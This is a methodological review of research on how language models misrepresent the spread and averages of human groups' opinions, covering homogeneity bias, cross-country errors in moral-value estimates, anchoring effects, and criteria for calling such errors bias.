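Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human level, but made it worse at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from the average. A model can therefore produce a realistic spread of answers while predicting the wrong differences between people.

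Checking one question at a time can also miss uniformity. Suppose half of a group supports a carbon tax, half supports a wealth tax, and the two opinions are unrelated. The group then contains four equally common combinations of views. If the simulated group also splits evenly on each tax, but everyone who supports one supports the other, it contains only two of those combinations. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites research on simulated philosophers whose answers were too strongly correlated across questions.

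### Low spread that comes from the method

*Temperature* controls how often a model chooses less probable words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same. At 0.5 they become 78, 20 and 2 percent, and the standard deviation falls from 0.67 to 0.47. At zero the model always answers 1. The software makes this adjustment after the model has calculated its probabilities, so a narrow spread of answers at a low temperature is not evidence that the original probabilities were concentrated on a few answers.

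Raising the temperature doesn't reliably restore a realistic spread of answers. According to *B-score* (2025), when GPT-4o picked a digit at a temperature of 1.5, it still chose 7 about 40 percent of the time, although each digit should come up 10 percent. The extra randomness can also produce nonsense instead of a wider range of opinions.

Asking a model for a single answer also narrows the spread, because it encourages a best guess. To distinguish this effect from a wrong estimate of how much the group varies, a researcher can ask the same model for the group's distribution of answers. If that distribution has about the right standard deviation but the simulated answers don't, the single-answer format is the more likely cause.

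### Comparing one group with another

If a model makes everyone too alike, a low spread for one group doesn't show that the model treats that group differently. The researcher also needs a comparison group, and data on the real spread of both groups. Suppose the real standard deviations are 2.0 for group X and 1.5 for group Y, and the model's are 1.0 and 0.75. The model correctly describes Y as more uniform than X, but it halves the spread of both. If the model's standard deviation for Y were 0.45 instead, the ratio of the model's spread to the real spread would be 0.5 for X and 0.3 for Y, so the model would understate Y's variety more than X's.

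A comparison between two groups can be unfair even when the temperature is the same for both. Suppose a model correctly gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent for one group and 80 percent for another. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 69 and 94 percent. The standard deviation of the answers falls by 6 percent for the first group and 41 percent for the second. A temperature of 1 avoids this distortion.

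In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 52,000 short texts, such as stories and biographies, about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They used white Americans as the control group. They then used a second program, called an encoder, to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written from the same prompt.

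Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about white Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference from white Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, while the difference between women and men was only 0.04. If similarity scores were normally distributed, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 60 percent of the time. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and described a man who overcame stereotypes.

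The study's margins of error are far too small because its statistical models treat about 13 million pairs of texts as separate observations, even though each text belongs to 499 pairs. The study also used only 13 kinds of text. The larger problem is that it has no human-written stories for comparison, so it can't show how varied the stories should have been. Its finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote less varied stories about minority characters than about white ones is still a reasonable cause for concern.

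The encoder may also bias the similarity scores. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoided encoders by having GPT-4 complete prompts about 18 features of everyday situations with a single word or expression. The differences between groups varied greatly with the feature and the wording, which suggests that some of the bias in earlier work came from the encoders. Lee and colleagues found the same racial pattern with six alternative encodings, but these encodings could share a bias. One check would be to swap only the group's name in a fixed set of stories and see whether the similarity scores change.

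A later paper, *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025), also measured how similar sentences were and found that six models represented members of some groups as more alike than members of others. The models' uncertainty about the next word hardly explained the difference. The models may have returned to the same themes in different words, or the similarity measure may have exaggerated the bias.

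### Answers that resemble outsiders' imitations

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models' answers with those of 3,200 American participants. Some participants spoke for their own group, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B, all since superseded, answered the same open-ended questions in the role of members of 16 groups.

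The researchers used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. When the models answered as a white person, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The models showed no such pattern when they judged whether messages were offensive.

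For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. Their test with names supports this explanation: giving the models a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants.

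Some of the resemblance to outsiders' guesses could arise because the model's answers vary so little. Suppose insiders' answers are split evenly between 2 and 8 on a scale, outsiders all guess 6.5, and the model always answers 5. The model matches the insiders' average exactly, but its answer is 3 points from each of theirs and only 1.5 from the outsiders' guess. One of the six measures compares averages, which avoids this problem, so its results are worth reading separately.

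The models' answers were less varied than insiders' answers for nearly every model, group and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to cover only three of five rating categories. People rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', which may have affected that count, but measures based on the text mostly also showed less variety. The prompts may also have reduced variety, because each set of 100 simulated answers came from a prompt naming only an identity, while 100 real women, for example, also differ in age, income and religion. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GPT-4.1's predictions in Ahn and colleagues' study were too narrow even with detailed personas.

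Later training as an assistant seems a more likely cause of uniform descriptions than the first stage of training, which Wang and colleagues blame. Assistant training tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations, and all four models had gone through some form of it. Wang and colleagues say the first stage rewards models for producing the likelier text, but this argument is weak. If 60 percent of writers continue a sentence one way and 40 percent another, a model gets the best average score by assigning exactly those probabilities. Its average penalty is then 0.97 bits, compared with 1.42 bits if it assigns 90 and 10 percent.

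Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made the wording of its answers as varied as people's, but only because the answers became incoherent. The other three measures of variety remained below the human level.

### How groups can be too uniform and too far apart

"Flattening" can also mean that a model makes different groups too similar to one another. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models for this, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B. It used World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The study sorted respondents from five countries into up to 687 small groups by traits such as age, sex and education, then measured how far apart the groups' answers were.

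In 43 of 52 combinations of model, question and method, the median distance between groups was smaller in the models' answers than in the survey. It was larger in the other nine, all of which concerned religious attendance or trust. The study may have found so much compression partly because it did not group people by political views, the trait behind the most extreme exaggeration in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. The models also tended to differentiate the wrong groups. Across a larger set of 164 combinations, which included specially trained versions, the median correlation between the models' distances and the real ones was .06. Giving every group the same average survey distribution was at least as accurate as using the model in 157 of those combinations.

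Sampling error makes the compression look somewhat worse than it is. The happiness question had about 39 respondents per group on average. If 30, 50, 15 and 5 percent of people choose its four options, two samples of that size from identical groups will typically be about 0.06 apart on the study's distance measure. The median distance between groups in the survey was 0.115, so chance contributed to it. For Mixtral 8x7B, an older model in the study, the distance was 0.033 when the researchers used its option probabilities, which contain no sampling error. A rough correction raises the ratio of the model's distance to the survey's from 0.29 to about 0.34, which is still far too low.

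These results concern the distance between groups, while Wang and colleagues measured variation within them. A model can overstate or understate either one. Da Silva and colleagues give an invented example with three groups of equal size on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Real average | Real standard deviation | Model's average | Model's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.3 | 3.34 | 0.81 |
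| B | 5 | 1.3 | 5.00 | 0.44 |
| C | 6 | 1.3 | 6.66 | 0.81 |

The model makes the members of each group too alike and exaggerates the gap between A and C by two thirds, yet the distribution for all three groups combined is exactly right. So the spread within each group can be wrong even when the ratio of standard deviations for the whole sample is near 1, like the 0.99 for the election survey. Researchers need to calculate the ratio separately for each group, and to compare the averages in scale points, because low spread inflates standardized gaps and eta-squared.

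Simulated respondents can be both too uniform and wrong about group averages. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), they agreed with one another more than people did. The model also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than white respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations. In the real data, Black respondents kept them open longer, by 0.11 standard deviations. Low spread can enlarge a standardized gap but cannot reverse it, so the model must also have been wrong about the averages. On the same question, it predicted a difference of 0.07 between city and county residents, when the real one was 0.41.

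## Testing whether accuracy falls for groups far from the training majority

Models may make larger errors about groups that write little of the training text, or that differ most from the people who write most of it. To test this, a researcher calculates a model's error for each group, measures how far each group is from the majority, and checks whether error rises with distance. When the groups are countries, the researcher can fit

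error = *a* + *b* × distance + *c* × survey quality,

where *b* is the extra error for each unit of distance among countries with equally good surveys. Leaving out survey quality could make a model look worse about poor countries than it is, because representative surveys are harder to carry out there.

For large national surveys, reaching people with little schooling or no internet access matters more than sampling error, which is rarely a problem. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a country's average is 0.02 points with 2,000 people and 0.07 with 200.

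Researchers have no standard measure of distance, and each of the common ones has a weakness.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural distance from the United States | How differently two populations answer the same survey | If the same survey is the criterion, its flaws affect both distance and error |
| Share of web text in the country's language | Roughly how much text a model has seen | Mexico and Spain share a language, and many Nigerians write in English |
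| Press or internet freedom | How openly people can write | Rises with wealth |
| Income or human development | How rich, healthy and educated a country is | Does not measure text at all |

The number of countries also limits what the test can show. With 48 countries, a correlation of .40 between distance and error has a 95 percent interval of .13 to .61. Even this interval is too narrow, because neighbouring countries often share a religion, language and history and so are not independent cases.

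### Forty-eight countries and six moral values

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, compared models' estimates of people's moral values with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate moral statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). They then asked models how the average person in each country would respond to the same statements, and repeated every question ten times.

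The test produced 103,680 answers from several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The questionnaire has 36 statements, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), so one model would give 17,280 answers and the total would match six model versions. The researchers ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

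The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate how much people in Western countries value care and authority, and to underestimate how much people in most countries, especially less Western ones, value equality and purity.

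The total error across the six values, measured as a Euclidean distance, was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Euclidean distance ignores direction, so estimates that are 0.3 points too high on all six values give a distance of 0.73, and so do estimates that are 0.3 points too low. The result adds to the evidence because it shows that the errors for Western and non-Western countries differed in size, not only in direction.

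Zewail and colleagues also checked whether language caused the pattern. They questioned 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, with a survey translated into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The pattern also appeared with a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, such as family values, reciprocity and bravery. That test used data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

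The replications make it unlikely that the result depends on English or on one questionnaire. It is less clear that the models represent non-Western people as morally worse, which would be valence inaccuracy. People approve of all six values, so a model that chose lower numbers for non-Western countries on any scale would produce the same result. Adding statements that express selfish or callous attitudes would separate the two explanations, because a model that represents a country's people as morally worse should give them higher scores on those statements.

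### Press freedom, wealth and access to the internet

Mohammad Atari, one of the study's four researchers, told Dolan that AI may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. This is plausible because people who can write freely leave a better record of what they think. But the Netherlands and Sweden are also rich, Western and almost entirely online, and any of these could explain the models' accuracy.

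Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tried to separate such factors by measuring each part of the WEIRD label on its own, using years of schooling for "educated", for example, and national income per person for "rich". They had GPT-3.5 Instruct, already an old model, answer 47 World Values Survey questions as an average person from each of 64 countries and territories, and from an unnamed country. They used the model's probabilities for the answer options to measure error by *Wasserstein distance*, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move for two distributions to match, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

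Nearly all the WEIRD measures were individually associated with smaller errors, but only income and being Western remained significant in a regression that included all five. Error fell by 0.47 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in income. The coefficient for being Western was −0.32 and barely significant (*p* = .047). The model also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well, so a comparison of Americans with Japanese or Chinese people would have missed the groups it represented worst.

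Qi and colleagues then tested whether three internet measures could explain these associations. Internet freedom accounted for roughly a quarter of the association with income and a third of that with being Western. The percentage of people online explained no significant part of either, and the total number of internet users was unrelated to the model's errors. This gives some support to Atari's suggestion about press freedom. However, the analysis assumes that nothing else affects both internet freedom and the model's errors, and a comparison of 64 countries at one time cannot establish that.

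Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) found the same general pattern with newer models and a different attribute. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, they had four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their personal characteristics. The models' average errors were 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The part of the error that personal characteristics could explain was larger in countries with lower income, lower human development and less internet use. The remaining country-specific error followed the same pattern for three of the models, but for Claude it was largely unrelated to these measures.

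Errors in predicting individuals are a weak test of how well a model represents their country, because they also depend on how much people in that country differ. If life satisfaction were normally distributed, a model that predicted the exact national average for everyone would have an average error of 1.4 points in a country with a standard deviation of 1.8, and 2.0 points in one with a standard deviation of 2.5. All the models were also least accurate about very dissatisfied people, so a country with many such people would have larger errors even if the model treated every country alike. The same problems affect the ordinary regression, so subtracting its error from the model's in each country would give a fairer comparison.

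### How a correlation of .90 can coexist with large errors

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) report results that look much better. They asked 20 models how acceptable people in a given country find things like divorce, bribery and political violence. Claude 3 Opus's scores correlated at .903 with averages from the World Values Survey, which covered 19 topics in 55 countries. GPT-4o's scores correlated at .890 and Gemini Pro's at .886. Earlier researchers had found correlations of only .35 to .41 for GPT-3.

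These correlations pool all 1,045 combinations of country and topic, so a model can score well by predicting which topics people everywhere condemn. If differences between topics made up 80 percent of the variation in the survey averages, a model that gave every country the worldwide average for each topic would have a correlation of √0.80, or .89. Calculating the correlation across countries separately for each topic, as in the earlier example of phone ownership and smoking, would show how well the model predicts differences between countries.

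The errors were also large. On the survey's scale of 1 to 10, even the three most accurate models were off by an average of 1.8 points on political violence, 1.4 on the death penalty and 0.8 on cheating on taxes. Mohammadi and colleagues report these errors as 0.41, 0.32 and 0.18 because they converted the survey's scale to one from −1 to 1.

Averaged across all 20 models, the correlation was .77 overall, .82 for Western regions and .61 for non-Western ones. The .90 is for the best model alone, so it is not comparable with these averages. The models did worst in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, much as in Zewail and colleagues' study.

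A model's correlation with the true scores can be lower in one region even if its errors are no larger there. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 in both regions and are unrelated to the true scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.36 in one region and 0.19 in the other, the correlations will be .82 and .61, the same gap that Mohammadi and colleagues found. True scores could vary more in the West if Western populations accept divorce and homosexuality but condemn bribery, while populations elsewhere condemn most of the behaviours on the list. Comparing average errors by region would avoid the problem.

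Mohammadi and colleagues counted refusals and "don't know" as 0, the middle of the converted scale, which could also inflate errors in some countries. If the answers given average −0.90 but a fifth of the sample doesn't answer, the country's score becomes −0.72. A model that correctly predicted −0.90 would then appear to be off by 0.18. People may be most reluctant to answer questions about homosexuality or political violence in countries where those subjects are dangerous to discuss, and those countries are more likely than others to be far from the training majority.

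### Prompting in the country's own language

Another way to study distance is to test whether a model's own moral judgments change with the language of the prompt. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini 13 moral questions in the languages that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study used in each country. They asked each question ten times per language and, for countries with several languages, weighted the answers by the share of interviews conducted in each language.

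The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but they still matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries look more alike than they are, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. A user therefore can't rely on writing in Arabic or Urdu to make the answers match local opinion.

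This does not test stereotype accuracy, because the prompt never mentioned a group. A model that condemns divorce when asked in Arabic has not estimated what Egyptians think about it. The method also cannot distinguish between countries that share a language. It uses the same Arabic answers for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, so even a perfect summary of opinion among Arabic speakers would be wrong about most of them.

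The developer's location does not seem to be a good measure of distance either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with people in both countries and found that American values persist in the Chinese models. One possible reason is that Chinese developers train on much of the same text.

### Errors that favour different groups on different topics

The studies so far suggest that models consistently represent Western populations better. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert and colleagues dispute this kind of conclusion. They found that models' answers to opinion polls were strongly biased and varied too little on each topic, but that the direction of the bias changed randomly from topic to topic. They call this *machine bias*, as distinct from a *social bias*, which would consistently favour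 the same groups.

Low variation helps explain how this could happen. If a model nearly always agrees with one statement and nearly always disagrees with another, it will resemble whichever groups most often give those answers, which might be retired farmers on one question and young city-dwellers on the next. A researcher who tested only a few questions could easily conclude that the model favours one of these groups.

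Machine bias and a Western advantage can both be real. Suppose a model's error is on average 3 percentage points larger for non-Western countries than for Western ones, but this difference varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the model will be more accurate about non-Western countries on 38 percent of topics. With six topics, the standard error of the average difference is 4.1 points, so the study would usually fail to detect the Western advantage. With 100 topics, the standard error falls to 1 point.

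By that standard, Zewail and colleagues' six values are a small sample of topics, though their second framework adds seven more. The statements all concern morality, and answers about loyalty, authority and purity tend to go together. Their result is good evidence about moral values, but it does not show that the same models are worse at estimating what Nigerians eat or how many own a car. Resampling topics as well as countries would show how much a result depends on the topics chosen.

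### A pull towards the majority or towards the middle

Errors about distant groups could arise because a model mixes what it knows about a group with what it knows about the majority. A simple formula is

estimate = *w* × group's true score + (1 − *w*) × anchor,

where *w* is the weight on the truth and the *anchor* is the score that pulls the estimate towards it. The anchor might instead be the middle of the scale, which is a natural guess for someone who is unsure.

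Suppose a group's true average is 3.2 on a five-point scale, the majority's is 4.2, the midpoint is 3 and *w* is 0.6. The two anchors give different estimates for both the group and the majority.

| | True score | Pulled towards the majority | Pulled towards the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 3.2 | 3.60 | 3.12 |
| Majority | 4.2 | 4.20 | 3.72 |

A pull towards the majority makes the estimate for the group 0.40 too high and leaves the estimate for the majority correct. A pull towards the middle makes both estimates too low, with the larger error in the estimate for the majority. The two pulls are harder to tell apart when the majority and the middle lie on the same side of the group. If the group's true average were 4.4 and the majority's 3.8, the estimate for the group would be too low in both cases, at 4.16 with a pull towards the majority and 3.84 with a pull towards the middle.

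People's estimates of percentages are strongly biased towards the middle. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) reanalysed a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their population was, for example, Muslim, Christian, unemployed or born abroad. On average, people overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases.

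Landy and colleagues explain this with a formula that works on *odds*, the share with an attribute divided by the share without it. With an anchor of 50 percent, it becomes

estimated odds = (true odds)^γ,

where γ is the weight on the truth. At a γ of 0.6, a person with perfect information would give 9 percent for a true share of 2 percent, 30 percent for 20 and 79 percent for 90. The full version lets the data determine the anchor. When the researchers took this pull into account, the typical error fell from 17 percentage points to 6. In a second survey, about the foreign-born share of 20 European populations, it fell from 9 points to 5.

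People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight, but in most of those countries the estimates were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. The formula therefore offers an explanation for these errors other than fear or media coverage, which commentators often blame. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) later extended the argument to Americans' overestimates of minority groups. Researchers who find that a model overestimates the size of a small group should therefore check whether it also overestimates other small percentages before looking for a cause specific to the group.

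A language model's average can also move towards the middle of the scale because the model spreads its answers evenly across the options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on questions from a US census survey. After the researchers removed the effects of option order, the models tended to choose every answer about equally often. On a five-point scale, choosing every answer equally often gives an average of 3. If 60 percent of a model's answers followed the group's real distribution and 40 percent were spread equally, its average for the group above would be 3.12, as in the table. Such a model would also seem most accurate about groups whose real answers are evenly divided, as OLMo did about Mongolia.

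### Which pull fits the moral-values results

Neither pull alone can explain Zewail and colleagues' results. A pull towards a Western profile should leave estimates for Western countries about right, but the models overestimated moral concern in those countries. A pull towards the middle would raise Western estimates only if the true averages were below the midpoint of 3, which is unlikely for a value such as care.

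A pull towards the worldwide average fits better. Suppose the true average is 3.6 in Western countries and 4.0 elsewhere, and the worldwide average is 3.85. If the model's estimates put a weight of 0.6 on the true average and 0.4 on the worldwide average, they are 3.70 for Western countries, which is too high, and 3.94 for the others, which is too low. This explanation requires non-Western countries to have higher true scores. PsyPost reports that people in less WEIRD societies do endorse purity more strongly. Even a model that gave the worldwide average for every country would then overestimate Western countries and underestimate the others.

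A pull towards Western scores combined with a general tendency to flatter would fit the results equally well. In the same example, pulling every estimate towards the Western 3.6 and then adding 0.1 also gives 3.70 and 3.94. The two explanations are mathematically identical for a single value, so testing more countries would not distinguish them. Testing unflattering attributes would, because a tendency to flatter should lower those estimates instead of raising them. Both explanations would also need to allow for differences between values, since the models underestimated purity and equality in most countries.

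The life-satisfaction study provides some evidence that models' predictions are anchored between the patterns of rich and poor countries. In the survey, income made more difference to life satisfaction in less developed countries. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that all four models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere, so they underestimated it in less developed countries and overestimated it in more developed ones. If the models had applied the pattern of rich countries to everyone, their predictions for rich countries would have been accurate.

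The same study also found that the models' predictions of life satisfaction varied less between countries than actual life satisfaction did. After adjustment for personal characteristics, countries' actual levels ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 above it, while the predictions typically stayed within half a point of the American level. The models missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and predicted that people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe would be only slightly less satisfied than average. The predictions could be skewed towards the United States or towards the worldwide average, because the American figure lies within the range of the other countries' figures.

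On moral questions, the anchor seems to depend on the topic. The table shows how Vicario and colleagues describe GPT-4o mini's own judgments and the explanation that best fits each result.

| Topic | Model's judgments compared with public opinion | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery, tax cheating, fare-dodging | Harsher almost everywhere | Neither pull |
| Abortion, divorce, homosexuality, casual sex | Clustered around the values of WEIRD countries | Pull towards the majority |
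| Suicide, prostitution, death penalty | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries | Either pull |
| Political violence | Often near the middle, though people everywhere mostly reject it | Pull towards the middle |

The paper contradicts itself about the second row. It says that the model is more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but also that people in WEIRD countries are more accepting and that the model's answers cluster near theirs. The model is therefore probably more permissive than people outside WEIRD countries.

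*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) likewise found that models treated most moral topics as more acceptable than survey respondents did, and attributed this to the liberal values of WEIRD societies. That may be right, but a tendency to give answers near the middle of the scale would also make any behaviour that most people condemn seem more acceptable. The study found no convincing evidence that larger or multilingual models were more accurate.

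With enough countries, a researcher can estimate the anchor rather than assume it. Plotting a model's estimates against the true scores gives a line with slope *w* and intercept (1 − *w*) × anchor. If the slope is 0.6, an intercept of 1.68 implies an anchor of 4.2, the majority's score in the first example, while an intercept of 1.20 implies an anchor of 3. Survey errors also flatten the line. If the true national averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 and poor sampling adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, even a perfect model will have a slope of about 0.7 and will seem to pull every country towards the worldwide average.

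The line also helps explain why accuracy falls with distance. If *w* is the same for every country, errors grow only because distant countries are further from the anchor. If *w* is 0.9 for countries with abundant text and 0.6 for countries with little, the model also has less information about the distant ones. Fitting separate lines for countries with abundant text and countries with little would distinguish these cases, which a correlation between distance and error cannot do.

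### Online samples and response styles

Zewail and colleagues collected their main sample online. In a country where many people are offline, the participants are likely to be more educated and better connected than the population, and weighting by age and sex does not correct for this. The model's true error could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured error. Suppose a model estimates a country's average for purity at 3.7, the online sample's average is 4.0 and the whole population's is 4.2. The measured error would be 0.3 points, but the true error would be 0.5. If the population's average were 3.8, the true error would be 0.1 points, and the other 0.2 would come from the sample.

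Online recruitment is unlikely to explain the whole regional pattern. Qi et al. and Mohammadi et al. also found lower accuracy outside the West, using the World Values Survey, which aims for nationally representative samples. But they tested different questions, so their results cannot show how large the error about moral values would be with a better sample.

Countries also differ in how people use rating scales. If people in one country agree more readily with any statement, they will score higher on all six values even if they care no more about morality than people elsewhere. The reference-group effect could also shift national averages. The researchers asked the models how people would *answer* the questionnaire, so a model that ignores these habits is still wrong. But in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail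 goes further and says that models portray people in less WEIRD countries as "less morally concerned than they actually are". That conclusion requires the questionnaire to measure moral concern equally well everywhere.

To check whether response style explains a model's errors, researchers can average each country's scores across the six values, then subtract the model's average from its estimates and the survey average from the survey scores. Suppose a model is 0.4 points too low on loyalty, authority and purity and 0.2 too low on the other three values. Its average error is −0.3, and the subtraction leaves errors of −0.1 and +0.1. If people in that country agree with every statement 0.3 points more readily, most of the original error came from their response style. If they actually care more about all six values, the subtraction hides a real error, so researchers should report results with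 and without it. A tendency to agree with every statement cannot explain all of Zewail and colleagues' results, because it would affect the six values about equally, and the models' underestimates were concentrated in equality and purity.

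## Deciding when an error counts as bias

A model's estimate can differ from the criterion because the survey is imprecise, because one wording happened to produce a high number, or because the model makes the same mistake about everyone. Few people would call any of these bias against a group. Five questions help to separate them from errors that deserve the name:

1. Is the discrepancy larger than the uncertainty of the criterion?
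2. Does it persist when the prompt changes?
3. Is it larger for some groups than for others?
4. Does it make the group look better or worse?
5. What will someone do with the estimate?

Suppose a letting agency is thinking of using a model to judge how risky tenants are. A researcher asks the model, in five different wordings, what percentage of tenants paid their rent late at least once last year. In a random survey, 15 percent of 1,200 native-born tenants and 18 percent of 300 foreign-born tenants said they had paid late.

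| Wording | Native-born, estimate | Error | Foreign-born, estimate | Error | Extra error for foreign-born |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | +2 | 29% | +11 | 9 |
| 2 | 24% | +9 | 34% | +16 | 7 |
| 3 | 20% | +5 | 31% | +13 | 8 |
| 4 | 22% | +7 | 36% | +18 | 11 |
| 5 | 22% | +7 | 30% | +12 | 5 |
| Average | 21% | +6 | 32% | +14 | 8 |

The survey's 95 percent margins are about 2 points for native-born tenants and 4 for foreign-born ones, so sampling error cannot explain either average error. But tenants may hide late payments. If 5 percent of each group paid late and denied it, the true figures would be 20 and 23 percent, and the model would be off by 1 point for native-born tenants and 9 for foreign-born ones. The extra error for foreign-born tenants would still be 8 points, because both survey figures would be too low by the same amount. It would shrink if only foreign-born tenants hid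 late payments, perhaps because they feared for their visas.

The errors are also positive under all ten wordings, and the extra error is never below 5 points. The 8-point difference has a margin of about 5 points once survey uncertainty and variation between wordings are combined, so the errors for the two groups clearly differ, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain. A pull towards the middle would raise both estimates by about 6 points, because the true percentages are close together, so it could explain the whole error about native-born tenants but not the extra 8 points.

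Paying late is unflattering, but one attribute can't show whether the model generally makes foreign-born tenants look bad. The researcher therefore tests ten favourable and ten unfavourable attributes that are about equally common. If the extra error averages +6 points on the unfavourable attributes and −5 on the favourable, the model is too negative about foreign-born tenants. If it averages +6 on both, the model gives higher percentages for them whatever the attribute.

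Finally, suppose the agency demands a larger deposit whenever the estimated risk is above 25 percent. With the model's estimates, every foreign-born applicant pays it, including the 82 percent who would never be late, and no native-born applicant does. With the survey's figures, nobody would pay it. The same error would hardly matter if no decision depended on it, as in a pub quiz.

*HALF* (2025) weights its scores by harm, sorting nine uses of language models into three tiers. Recruitment and medical decision support have a weight of 3, while education and translation have a weight of 2, so a 4-point gap in recruitment (4 × 3 = 12) counts for more than a 5-point gap in translation (5 × 2 = 10). The weights are value judgements, so the unweighted results are worth publishing too.

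### What different researchers call bias

Statisticians call the random variation between wordings *variance*. They reserve *bias* for error that remains after averaging, even if it affects all groups equally. By this definition, a model that overestimated late payment by 6 points for everyone would be biased.

Studies that compare a model's accuracy across countries test for unequal error, which need not run in any particular direction. A model might be off by 14 points about one group and 6 about another, but portray both groups too favorably as often as too unfavorably. Directional error is closer to the everyday meaning of bias. Judd and Park's valence inaccuracy and what Boelaert and colleagues call social bias are both forms of it. A study of late rent alone could not distinguish social bias from machine bias, because it covers only one topic.

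Many AI benchmarks define bias without reference to error. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, quote three well-known examples. HELM defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", BOLD tests whether a model associates some groups with negative emotions more often than others, and DiscrimEval measures differences in how likely a model is to approve people from different groups. Under this approach, a model that correctly answered 15 and 18 percent in the rental example would be biased, while a model that answered 21 percent for both groups would not.

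For descriptive beliefs, it seems best to call an error "bias" only if it passes the first three tests, and to say separately whether it is also directional. How an estimate is used affects how serious the bias is, but not whether it exists.

### Ratings of harm

Another approach is to ask people which of a model's associations are harmful. *StereoTales* had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write about 650,000 stories, and found 1,580 links between traits that appeared more often than chance would predict. It then asked 247 people in Britain to judge 50 links each. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each link reinforces a harmful stereotype, and also said whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data. The instructions explained that a real pattern can still be harmful, so neither answer determined the other.

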